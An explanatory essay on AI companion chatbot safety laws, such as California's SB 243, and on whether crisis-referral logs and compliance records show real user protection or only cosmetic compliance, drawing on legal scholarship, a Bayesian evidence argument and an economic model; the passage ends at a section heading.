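# When AI safety logs show real protection and when they show compliance only on paper

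## What safety logs record and which laws require them

A safety log is a company's record of a protective step taken in one of its products. For an AI chatbot, that step is usually a message, such as an AI disclosure or a crisis referral. An AI disclosure tells users that they are talking to a machine, either once or repeatedly during a long conversation. A crisis referral directs users to a hotline, text line or other crisis service. Since 2025, several American states have passed laws that require companies to send such messages, and some of these laws also require companies to count the referrals and publish the total.

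The laws mostly concern companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples, though *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) notes that California's definition may also cover tutoring tools and general assistants. The California statutes use the term "operator" for the company that makes the chatbot available. Legislators have pointed to several suicides that followed long exchanges with chatbots. The best known in California is that of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old whose parents blame a chatbot, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026).

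From July 2027, every operator in California must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued, and a state office will post the figures online. Suppose one operator reports 40,000 and another 900. The first may have more users, more users in distress, software that is good at recognising despair, software that mistakes song lyrics for despair, or a chatbot that brings up suicide itself. The second may have a safe product or a detector that misses nearly everything. Nobody can tell from the two numbers which explanation is right, or whether a rise the following year would be good or bad.

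An older worry about corporate rules is cosmetic compliance, meaning policies, training and records that reduce a firm's legal exposure without reducing the misconduct or harm they address. Decoupling is a gap between policy and practice, or between a practice that staff follow and the result they expected from it. An operator acting in good faith can have the second kind of gap if it sends every referral the law requires but no user becomes safer.

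### Six links from risk to protection

Preventing an injury after a dangerous conversation takes six steps, and protection fails if any one of them fails. Dana, an invented user, will serve as the example.

1. **A risky conversation occurs.** Dana is nineteen and talks to a companion chatbot most nights. At one in the morning she writes that she no longer sees a reason to be alive.
2. **The operator's software detects it.** A safety trigger, which is a rule or classifier that starts a protective step when a conversation shows signs of risk, flags her message.
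3. **The chatbot issues a response.** Dana's screen shows a crisis referral with the number of 988, the American suicide and crisis lifeline.
4. **The user notices it.** Dana reads the referral and does not scroll past.
5. **The user acts differently.** She calls the number, or wakes her sister.
6. **Harm is averted.** Dana does not hurt herself that night, and without the referral she would have.

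A typical log entry for that night would record the time, the session number, the name of the trigger and the version of the message shown. These fields cover detection and response, the two steps that happen inside the operator's software.

The log records a risky conversation only if the conversation sets off the trigger. If Dana had written something less direct, the trigger might not have fired, and her conversation would have been a missed case, meaning a risky conversation with no log entry. A trigger's sensitivity is the share of risky conversations it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. Nobody can calculate either rate from the log alone, because both require an independent judgement of which conversations were risky.

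Logs record less about what happens after the response. An operator can log that the referral appeared on the screen, and perhaps that Dana tapped the link, but a tap is a weak sign of attention and its absence proves little, since she may have dialled the number on her phone. The company cannot see whether she woke her sister. No entry about a single person could establish that the message averted harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Finding out requires comparing groups of users on outcome measures such as contact with a crisis service, self-harm or death.

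The log doesn't measure whether referrals help anyone, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations like Dana's. The trigger catches 700, and the chatbot issues a referral in 693 of those. Perhaps 400 users read it, 40 of them contact somebody, and 10 of the 40 would otherwise have hurt themselves. The log would record 693 referrals and a delivery rate of 99%. It would record the same figures if all 400 readers had ignored the referral and nobody had been helped. In both cases, it would omit the 300 conversations the trigger missed.

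### California's Senate Bill 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the 2027 figures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed a chatbot law earlier in 2025, but California's was the first with specific protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

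Its duty of AI disclosure is conditional. An operator must show a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must give the notice in any case and repeat it at least every three hours together with a reminder to take a break. (A second statute, Adam's Law, replaces these rules for minors during 2027 and adds independent child-safety audits, as Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain.)

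An operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a crisis protocol for preventing the production of content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

Section 22603 contains the reporting duty. Each year, beginning on 1 July 2027, the operator must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention three items:

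- the number of crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year;
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users;
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The first report will therefore cover 2026. The office must post data from the reports on its website, but the section does not require it to check or interpret them.

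The report "shall include only the information" on that list, and no personal information about users. The privacy restriction is easy to defend, but limiting the report to the list excludes figures needed to interpret the referral count, such as the number of users, the number of conversations, or the number of people who received several referrals in one night. An operator may publish these figures elsewhere, but they won't appear in the state's table. The section also leaves unclear whether the total should include referrals to users outside California.

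The same section requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it defines neither "evidence-based" nor "suicidal ideation", as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out when the law passed. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson says she knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. She describes a test in which a user wondered about death without mentioning a plan, and the model treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. She argues that such missed cases will make it hard for operators to produce accurate transparency reports. Oddly, the section also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by a sound method but to report how often they sent a message instead.

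Individuals enforce the chapter through private lawsuits. A person who suffers injury in fact from a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That remedy suits a user like Dana, who never received her referral, but it is hard to see who could show an injury from a wrong number in an annual report.

### How the detection count became a referral count

Earlier versions of the bill would have required different counts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for an April hearing, describes a yearly report on how often the operator detected suicidal ideation in users and how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Operators would also have had to undergo regular third-party audits. The committee's staff noted that the bill did not specify what the department receiving the report should do with it.

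The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) describes the bill as it stood in July, when it named the Office of Suicide Prevention as the recipient and required independent audits with a public summary. The analysis refers in its summary to interactions in which the operator *detected* suicidal ideation, but in its discussion to the number of times users *expressed* it. It does not address the difference between the two, which is the number of cases the operator missed.

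The chatbot bill faced two objections that summer. The Assembly committee saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories of controversial speech, and the bill's duty to count users' remarks about suicide looked somewhat similar. The committee thought the bill was narrower than that law and its purpose compelling, but noted that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wanted to refine the section. The other objection came from industry. In the July edition of the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a coalition led by the trade group TechNet argues that reports and audits would burden general-purpose models without significantly reducing risk.

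Amendments on 4 September then removed both counts and the audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) for the amended text lists the referral count and the protocols in their place, and describes the change as replacing third-party audits with self-reporting. The new count is consistent with the constitutional concern, since it covers the operator's own messages and no longer classifies what users write. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support, warning that the amendments could give parents and users "a false sense of protection".

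A detection count would have had the same main weakness as a referral count, because a trigger that misses many cases makes both small. The two together would have been more useful than either alone, since a regulator could have checked what fraction of detected cases led to a referral, but no version of the bill required both. Losing the count of times a chatbot brought up suicide was more serious, because it was the only number in any draft about danger coming from the product itself. The audits would have verified compliance with the bill's requirements, so they could have caught an operator that invented its figures. But they would have been process audits, which check whether policies exist and staff followed them, not whether harm fell.

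### Other states and the European Union

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, used a broader definition in *AI Chatbots* (2026) and counted sixteen states with chatbot legislation of any kind by the end of July. More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for the year.

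All twelve companion chatbot laws require disclosure that the chatbot is AI and a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, but the details differ. Washington requires the disclosure at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, or every hour for minors, even if no one would mistake the chatbot for a person. Washington also requires the protocol to cover eating disorders.

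Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures beyond a single message for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. If Dana keeps writing about suicide after her referral, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires the operator's protocol to provide "additional intervention", chosen using clinical best practices. The statute doesn't specify the intervention, but this is the only provision in the three West Coast laws that covers what happens after the referral has appeared and failed to help.

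The reporting duties cover less than the protocols do. Oregon operators must post a public report every year with the number of referrals and the details of the protocol, but the report need not include the further interventions. Washington operators must publish the number of referral notifications alongside their safeguards. The three states have noticeably different rules on conduct but require the same statistic, so a researcher comparing the effects of their laws would find referral counts but no outcome measures.

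The European Union's AI Act makes logging a design requirement for high-risk AI systems. Article 12(1), quoted in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's operation traceable and help people identify situations that present a risk. Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides differently.

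These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same December date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Companionship is not among those uses, so a companion chatbot would come under the logging rules only if it also did something on the list, such as reading emotions from a user's voice or face, or if it counted as high-risk under product law, as some medical devices do.

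A European-style event log is much more detailed than a yearly total, and an investigator could reconstruct Dana's night from it. But a detailed log isn't always usable. Guda and his co-authors deployed AI agents to check the identity of credit customers, and found that their system had logged its tool calls in a form that nobody could trace back to individual decisions.

### How far a record should change one's mind

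A record supports the claim that protection is real only so far as the record would be less likely under a cosmetic programme. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the protection works than if it is cosmetic:

likelihood ratio = P(record, if protection works) ÷ P(record, if cosmetic)

Updating a belief means multiplying the prior odds by the ratio. Someone with no idea whether an operator's programme works starts at odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% probability.

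Suppose the operator produces a full delivery log, with a referral for every conversation that its trigger flagged. A working programme would nearly always produce such a log, say with probability 0.99. A cosmetic programme would usually produce one too, say with probability 0.95, because automatic messages cost almost nothing to send and the law requires the log. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so the log raises belief that the programme works from 50% to 51%.

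Outsiders can instead run test conversations, which are scripted to show how the live product responds. Some of the scripts express despair as indirectly as real users often do. If a working programme passes with probability 0.9 and a cosmetic one with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3. A pass then moves even odds to 3 to 1, raising belief that the programme works to 75%. These probabilities are invented, and what matters is how far apart the two in each row are.

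| Evidence | Probability if protection works | Probability if cosmetic | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delivery log | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 51% |
| Delivery log with gaps | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Outside test passed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 75% |
| Outside test failed | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 13% |

Delivery logs are worth keeping because gaps in them are a serious warning, as the row for a log with gaps shows. A complete log provides almost no reassurance, but regulators can make good use of logs by collecting them to find operators that cannot even send the message.

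After the first month, further full monthly logs add almost no evidence, because software that sends the message in January will, barring a fault, also send it in December, whether or not anyone reads it. If twelve monthly logs were independent evidence, their ratios would multiply to about 1.6 and belief would reach 62%.

California's published referral count is usually weaker evidence than a delivery log. Unless we know how many users and risky conversations an operator had, a count of 40,000 referrals is about as probable under a working programme as under a cosmetic one, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. But an extreme count can be informative. If an operator with millions of users reported only a dozen referrals, that would suggest a problem with its programme. A written protocol is no stronger evidence than the count, because a firm interested only in its legal position has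 every reason to write a good one.

The test treats programmes as either working or cosmetic, but real ones fall between the two. Its result also depends on the starting odds. After the passed outside test, a sceptic who began at 20% would be at 43%, while the undecided observer would be at 75%. The probabilities also depend on how the evidence was produced. If the operator learned the scripts in advance and tuned its trigger to them, a cosmetic programme might pass with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3. The ratio would then fall to about 1.1, and the same passed test would move an undecided observer only to 53%.

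## How compliance on paper arises and how the law rewards it

A complete delivery log is weak evidence that a programme works, but American courts and prosecutors have given firms credit for broadly similar records for more than thirty years. Most of the research on why they do so concerns fraud, workplace safety and job discrimination, where the laws are old enough to have a track record. Chatbot laws are too new to have one, but they impose familiar requirements, such as a written protocol and a yearly count.

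### A discount for having a programme

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), by the American law professor Kimberly Krawiec, gives a detailed legal account of how compliance on paper arises. It starts with the reduced fines available to firms that have compliance programmes. Under the US Sentencing Commission's 1991 guidelines for organisations, a court fines a convicted firm by multiplying a base amount by a figure between 0.05 and 4, depending on how culpable the firm was. An "effective program to detect and prevent violations of the law" takes three points off the culpability score, which can reduce the fine by up to 60%. Other authorities copied the idea. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower civil penalties to firms with such programmes, and prosecutors weighed them in deciding whether to bring charges. In 1999 the Supreme Court let employers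 avoid punitive damages for some acts of their managers by showing a good-faith effort to obey discrimination law.

Judges struggle to assess whether a compliance programme is "effective", because they usually see it after something has gone wrong and have little means of telling how much misconduct it prevented in other years. They can see a code of conduct, a training schedule, a hotline and a compliance officer, but a firm can acquire all of these without changing how its staff behave. If the misconduct is profitable, the firm has a reason to adopt the programme and continue the misconduct. Honest firms adopt the same programme, because any large organisation will have a violation sooner or later and will not want to be a defendant without a programme. Krawiec therefore expects too little deterrence and a lot of wasted money.

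She also asks who decides what an effective programme contains. The law leaves much of that open, and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance programmes have filled the gap with advice to buy more of them. Some people in the trade called the guidelines "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". Early drafts had no discount for compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for one. The commission had considered basing fines on the social harm of an offence and the probability of detecting it, but gave up because it could not measure all the harm and had no reliable data on detection. The discount has the same problem, since without such data it is just as hard to tell whether a programme has reduced harm or improved detection.

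Krawiec relied on other people's studies for her claim that programmes do little. Surveys of ethics codes had conflicting results, and many only asked employees for their opinions. In the most thorough study, 57 employees of four large Canadian companies could give almost no examples of a code changing what they did. She found only three large studies of the structures that the guidelines recommend. None showed a deterrent effect, and in one of them firms with more of these structures had more wilful and repeated violations of workplace safety law. That correlation doesn't show that programmes cause violations, since a firm in trouble has more reason to adopt one. With so few studies, the evidence supports her narrower conclusion, that it was too weak to justify the discount, better than it supports the idea that programmes are generally useless.

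Krawiec reports that from 1994 to 2001 only two organisations received a lower sentence because they had an effective programme. She attributes this to the firms that reached sentencing, which were mostly small. Many had no programme, or were ineligible because senior managers had taken part in the offence. Large firms usually settled first, and their programmes counted in the negotiations. If she is right, the low number is weak evidence that judges were hard to impress, and firms earn most of the reward in private talks, where it is harder for outsiders to learn how closely anyone examined the programme.

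In *Testing Compliance*, Garrett and Mitchell (2020) explain why firms rarely test their own compliance programmes and show the results. A test that finds failures creates a document that prosecutors, plaintiffs and journalists can use, and it embarrasses the staff who built the programme. A regulator who imposed the programme has similar reasons not to learn that it failed. Garrett and Mitchell call this the "compliance trap". They found that almost all Fortune 100 companies publicly describe an extensive compliance apparatus, but few describe any systematic attempt to assess its effects.

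Even good information about compliance can stay private. After Siemens pleaded guilty to foreign bribery offences in 2008, it accepted four years of supervision by two monitors, who reported on its new compliance programme. When reporters asked for the reports, the Justice Department opposed their release, partly because competitors would get a "free roadmap" to what works. That is an odd objection from a department that prosecutes bribery, since the reports could help other companies prevent it.

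Chatbot operators face the same problem. An operator that searched its old conversations for missed cases would learn how well its trigger works, but it would also compile a list of users it had failed.

### How judges came to accept the structures

The firms Krawiec describes act out of calculation, but Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how the same result can arise without cynicism. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate but does not specify what they must set up to comply. Employers who wanted to show that they were obeying the law created visible measures such as anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. These spread from firm to firm until they seemed a normal part of good management. Employers' lawyers then presented them in court as proof of good faith, and judges began to agree. Edelman called this process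 legal endogeneity, because the organisations that the law regulates help to determine what it means.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred from a structure's existence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously examining whether the structure worked. Deference increased over the period and was most likely when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory depended on something the judge could not observe, such as the employer's intent.

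*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to test whether deference was associated with who won. Trained law students had coded how each opinion treated 45 types of structure. In the district courts, deference appeared in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in over 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the coders found it in no opinions before 1980 and in almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

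In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy told staff to complain to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and gave them no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of even a partial win by about two-thirds. An employee's chance would fall from 43%, the sample average, to about 20%, or to about 19% if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

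The figures do not prove that deference decided the cases. A judge may settle on a winner for other reasons and mention the grievance procedure afterwards. Krieger and her co-authors give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole association. It was stronger among liberal judges, who generally favour employees and so had less reason to look for an excuse to rule against them. It also persisted in rulings on employers' requests for judgment without a trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. Nobody measured, however, whether the employers had discriminated. If employers with formal procedures discriminate less, judges who relied on those procedures without examining them may sometimes have reached the right answer.

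By the end of the period, though, such structures would have been poor evidence that a firm was well run. Krawiec cites a figure that over 90% of Fortune 500 companies had an ethics code. Suppose half of those companies are well run and all of the well-run ones have a code. Then more than 80% of the badly run ones must have a code too, and the likelihood ratio is below 1.25. These structures may have been useful evidence when few firms had them, but judges began to rely on them more as they spread and their value as evidence fell.

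The chatbot laws could speed this up. In employment law, firms took decades to settle on a standard set of structures. California's SB 243 requires the crisis protocol and the annual count from the start. Every operator that obeys the law will therefore have both, so they will only help identify the operators that don't obey it.

### Policy, practice and result

Sociologists first used the word "decoupling" for organisations that adopt a policy and carry on as before. Krieger and her co-authors describe equal opportunity offices whose managers had no authority to change anything, and discipline procedures that covered up discrimination. Decoupling would also occur if an operator published a crisis protocol and then switched off its trigger because referrals were interrupting too many conversations.

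A process audit can catch that operator, but only an outcome measure can reveal a gap between practice and result. In 2012 the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell predicted that such gaps would become more common as outsiders monitored organisations more closely, because monitoring pushes organisations to carry out their policies whether or not the policies work. Software adds to this effect because it applies a policy consistently. It is hard to get ten thousand supervisors to follow a harassment policy, but a chatbot will send the same message whenever a user's words trigger it. Among competent operators, then, a safety log will mostly rule out a gap between policy and practice, which was already the less likely of the two.

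### A model of when signalling pays

Krawiec and Edelman explain why paper compliance is attractive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) adds a rule, based on an economic model of the AI industry, for when firms will prefer it to real protection. In the paper, "proxy compliance" means that a firm meets the visible requirement while doing less about harm than would be best for society.

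The players in the game are a vendor, which makes an AI system, and a deployer, a business that buys it. The regulator is represented only by a set of fixed rules.

1. The vendor chooses its auditability, *t*, which is how far others can examine the system, and its mitigation, *e*, which is work that actually lowers the risk.
2. The deployer buys the system if *t* reaches a required floor, and then decides how much monitoring, *m*, to do.
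3. Harm occurs with probability θ − *e*, where θ is the risk without mitigation. Usable evidence emerges with probability *p* = 1 − exp(−α*t* − β*m*). The constants α and β state how much evidence auditability and monitoring yield.

If the sale goes through, the vendor's payoff is

*B* − ½*k*ₜ*t*² − ½*k*ₑ*e*² − λ*F*(θ − *e*)(*p* + Δ)

Here *B* is the benefit of the sale, and the next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation. Both costs rise faster the more the vendor does. The last term is the expected penalty, which depends on the scale of penalties (λ*F*), the probability of harm and the chance of evidence. Independent audits add Δ to the chance of evidence.

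Once the vendor has reached the floor, more auditability costs money and makes the vendor easier to catch, so it stops exactly there. Mitigation brings in no extra sales. It pays only by reducing the expected penalty, and the vendor stops when the next unit would cost more than it saves. (The saving includes a small bonus, because a deployer facing less risk monitors less.)

Deployers could make up for weak regulators by watching the product themselves. But evidence is useful to a deployer only if it can demand compensation or leave, and leaving is expensive once its business depends on the system. The model represents this lock-in by a switching cost, *s*. As *s* rises, the deployer monitors less, less evidence emerges, and the vendor cuts its mitigation. Without independent audits, enough lock-in always produces proxy compliance if

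(λ*F* ÷ *k*ₑ)(1 − exp(−α*t*)) < socially best mitigation

with *t* at the required floor. The left side is the mitigation the vendor would choose if nobody monitored and all the evidence came from the auditability it was forced to provide. In Burnat and Davidson's example the initial risk is 0.6, the floor is 0.2, and the other constants apart from *s* and Δ equal 1. The left side is then 0.18, while the best mitigation is 0.6, which would remove the risk entirely.

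| Setting | Switching cost | Audit exposure | Visible compliance | Mitigation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audits | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audits | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 |

Visible compliance is the same in every row, so someone with only the vendor's documents could not tell the product that causes harm 37% of the time from the one that never does.

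Easier switching reduces the risk but leaves most of it. Independent audits can remove the risk at any level of lock-in, and in the example an audit exposure of 0.42 is enough. Mandatory incident reports have a similar effect if they reach the regulator in usable form. Liability that depends on the harm itself also has a similar effect, with the advantage that the vendor cannot weaken it by controlling the evidence.

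These results depend on the model's assumptions more than they appear to. Audits work in the model because Δ is defined as exposure that the vendor can't influence, and Burnat and Davidson accept that a captured or ceremonial audit would add little to it. They chose the numbers for illustration. The model also has a single vendor with no reputation to lose over time, so it leaves out one of the main reasons a real company might do more than the law requires.

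A companion chatbot usually has no business customer between the operator and the user. Monitoring would fall to users like Dana, who cannot see the cases the trigger misses and may be too attached to the companion to leave. This resembles the model's extreme case, in which there is no monitoring and mitigation depends entirely on how much evidence the required records yield. With α at 1, raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.8 would increase mitigation from 0.18 to 0.55. With α at 0.1, it would increase mitigation only from 0.02 to 0.08. A yearly referral count is a low-α record, so requiring more records like it would do little for users.

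### Legal tests that try to look past the paper

Judges and prosecutors know that policies are easy to write, and several legal tests require more than a policy. The best known in employment law comes from two 1998 Supreme Court decisions, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. It applies when a supervisor has created a hostile environment for an employee without firing, demoting or otherwise formally penalising them. The employer can avoid liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided.

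The Court never held that a written policy was enough to show reasonable care, but according to Krawiec, many lower courts have treated it as enough. In a 2002 case, a federal appeals court ruled for an employer that had a policy, a complaint procedure the employee had not used, and a two-hour training session.

Chatbot operators can adapt the part of the defence about unused opportunities by arguing that they offered help and the user did not take it. In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. That number can also count against the operator, because if the referrals did not change what he was doing, the operator had many chances to notice that they were not working.

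The Sentencing Commission tightened its test in 2004. Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines now requires a firm to exercise due diligence and promote a culture of obeying the law. It lists seven minimum elements, including board oversight, training and consistent discipline. The firm must also periodically reassess its risks and evaluate the programme's effectiveness, duties that a programme that existed only on paper would not meet. But the section keeps the older rule that failing to prevent the offence in question does not by itself make a programme ineffective. The rule is fair, because even a very good programme will sometimes fail, though it means a firm can satisfy the test without showing that offences became rarer.

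Federal prosecutors use a longer list of questions, the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*. The main ones are whether the programme is well designed, whether the firm gives it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. A September 2024 revision added questions about how the firm manages the risks of the AI it uses, how it checks that the system does what it should, what standard of human decision-making it compares the system with, and how quickly it could detect and correct bad decisions. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need in time, and whether the firm invests as seriously in technology for compliance as in technology for making money. An operator that ran constant experiments on how to keep users talking, but none on whether they read crisis referrals, would find it hard to answer the last question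 well.

These are the right questions for telling working protection from cosmetic protection, but no set standard defines a passing answer, and prosecutors ask them only when they are already considering a criminal case. The questions also help only if prosecutors press for real answers. Garrett and Mitchell found in 2020 that prosecutors rarely insisted on tests of whether a programme worked, even when a firm had pleaded guilty.

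Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, addresses this through directors' duties. In *Caremark* (1996), its Court of Chancery held that directors could be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as an "utter failure" to attempt to set up a reasonable reporting system. This posed little threat to directors until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. The company argued that it had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's suit go ahead because the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for being informed about food safety. Following the regulations did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring food safety, the company's most important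 risk. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after the two 737 MAX crashes.

User safety is plausibly the same kind of risk for a company whose main product is a companion chatbot as food safety was for the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. The case gives the company's directors a reason to demand regular reports, but much less reason to demand good ones. A board that received a referral count every quarter, discussed it and took it for good news would be hard to accuse of an utter failure.

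### Documents as a defence and as a promise

Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 2025, gives documentation explicit legal weight. It regulates mental health chatbots, which hold conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. In some proceedings, suppliers of these chatbots can raise an affirmative defence, which lets them avoid liability even if the accusation is otherwise sound. The supplier must prove that it wrote a detailed policy, filed it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection, kept records on matters such as the underlying model and the handling of user data, and followed the policy at the time in question.

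The bill requires the policy to describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the supplier tests the product before and after release, and what the chatbot does when a user is at acute risk. The supplier must also have followed the policy, so the defence should fail if it did not. But the defence can still succeed if following the policy failed to protect users. A supplier could test regularly, respond to every crisis as its policy required, and keep the defence without ever finding out whether users were safer.

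California's SB 243 contains no such defence, but records made under it may still help operators. In an ordinary negligence suit, a defendant can generally offer compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. Jurors may give a record of 40,000 referrals more weight than it deserves.

Consumer-protection law treats the same documents differently, because a company can be liable for what it tells the public about safety. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports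 that the alleged deceptions include giving the impression that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The states want changes to the product as well as money. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

Florida had brought the first such case in June. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida wants the court to stop the company from "continuing to misrepresent ChatGPT as safe", in the words of EPIC, an American privacy group.

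In a deception claim, the state has to show that the company's statements were misleading, and an internal test with bad results is excellent evidence of that. The state does not have to show what an adequate safety programme would contain, which is the question that the judges in Edelman's sample could not resolve. One weakness is that a company can defend itself by promising less. The threat of such a claim also strengthens the compliance trap, because a company that never ran the test has no bad results to hand over.

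In its public response, OpenAI said it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", named parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and conceded that no system is perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A press statement is not a legal defence, and these features may well help. But the states' complaint is about what happened to users, and a break reminder answers it only if it changes what users do. Fortune reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media said the same month that some protections in OpenAI's version for teenagers did not work as intended. OpenAI released that version in August, possibly after all the incidents in the lawsuits, so its current safeguards could be better than the ones the lawsuits concern.

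### When visible structures lead to real change

Defenders of compliance programmes can accept much of this and still argue that written policies are a useful start. A company with a crisis protocol has at least put somebody in charge of it. Krawiec herself thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations and may use their programmes to do so. Some structures have also worked. Krieger and her co-authors, who are critical of corporate policies, report that agreements with goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities did increase their numbers in management. Under those agreements, employers had to answer for reaching a stated result. Diversity training did much less, and it set no such target.

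A written commitment can also help employees who argue for safety inside the company. Suppose a product manager wants to make the trigger less sensitive because referrals drive users away. A safety engineer is more likely to win the argument by showing that the change would breach a protocol the company has published and filed with a state office than by objecting on principle. But the engineer needs some authority, or access to someone who has it. The equal opportunity officers in Krieger's account could do nothing with a policy that supported their position.

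The commitment may also become enforceable from outside the company. The Federal Trade Commission has for years brought deception cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including promises that no law required. It could treat a specific crisis protocol the same way. The statement "We take user safety seriously" is almost impossible to breach, whereas an outsider can use a five-minute test conversation to check a promise that any user who mentions suicide will see a crisis line in the next reply. Lawyers will prefer the vague statement for this reason, so the benefit is likely to appear only where a statute or regulator dictates how precise the protocol must be.

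Burnat and Davidson's model supports the defenders on one point. Raising the required floor increases mitigation, because failures are easier to prove in a more auditable product. Since the gain comes entirely through evidence of failure, a log could contribute to it by including complaints, missed cases found on review and users who returned in worse distress, but not by recording only messages successfully sent.

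Much also depends on when the firm gets its reward. If a court or prosecutor gives credit as soon as the structure exists, the firm has little reason to improve it, and other firms learn from each favourable decision that they can get credit without improving theirs. An operator that had to show results before claiming credit would have to keep working on the protocol after publishing it.

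## What happened when compliance programmes were measured against results

Researchers can compare a compliance record with results only where somebody has counted the harm separately. Hospitals record deaths, American factories report toxic emissions to the federal government, and insurers keep files on injured workers. Most fields have no such records. The closest parallel to a safety log comes from surgery. Thousands of hospitals adopted similar checklists within a few years, and one Canadian province made its hospitals report publicly how often they used them.

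### A checklist in eight hospitals

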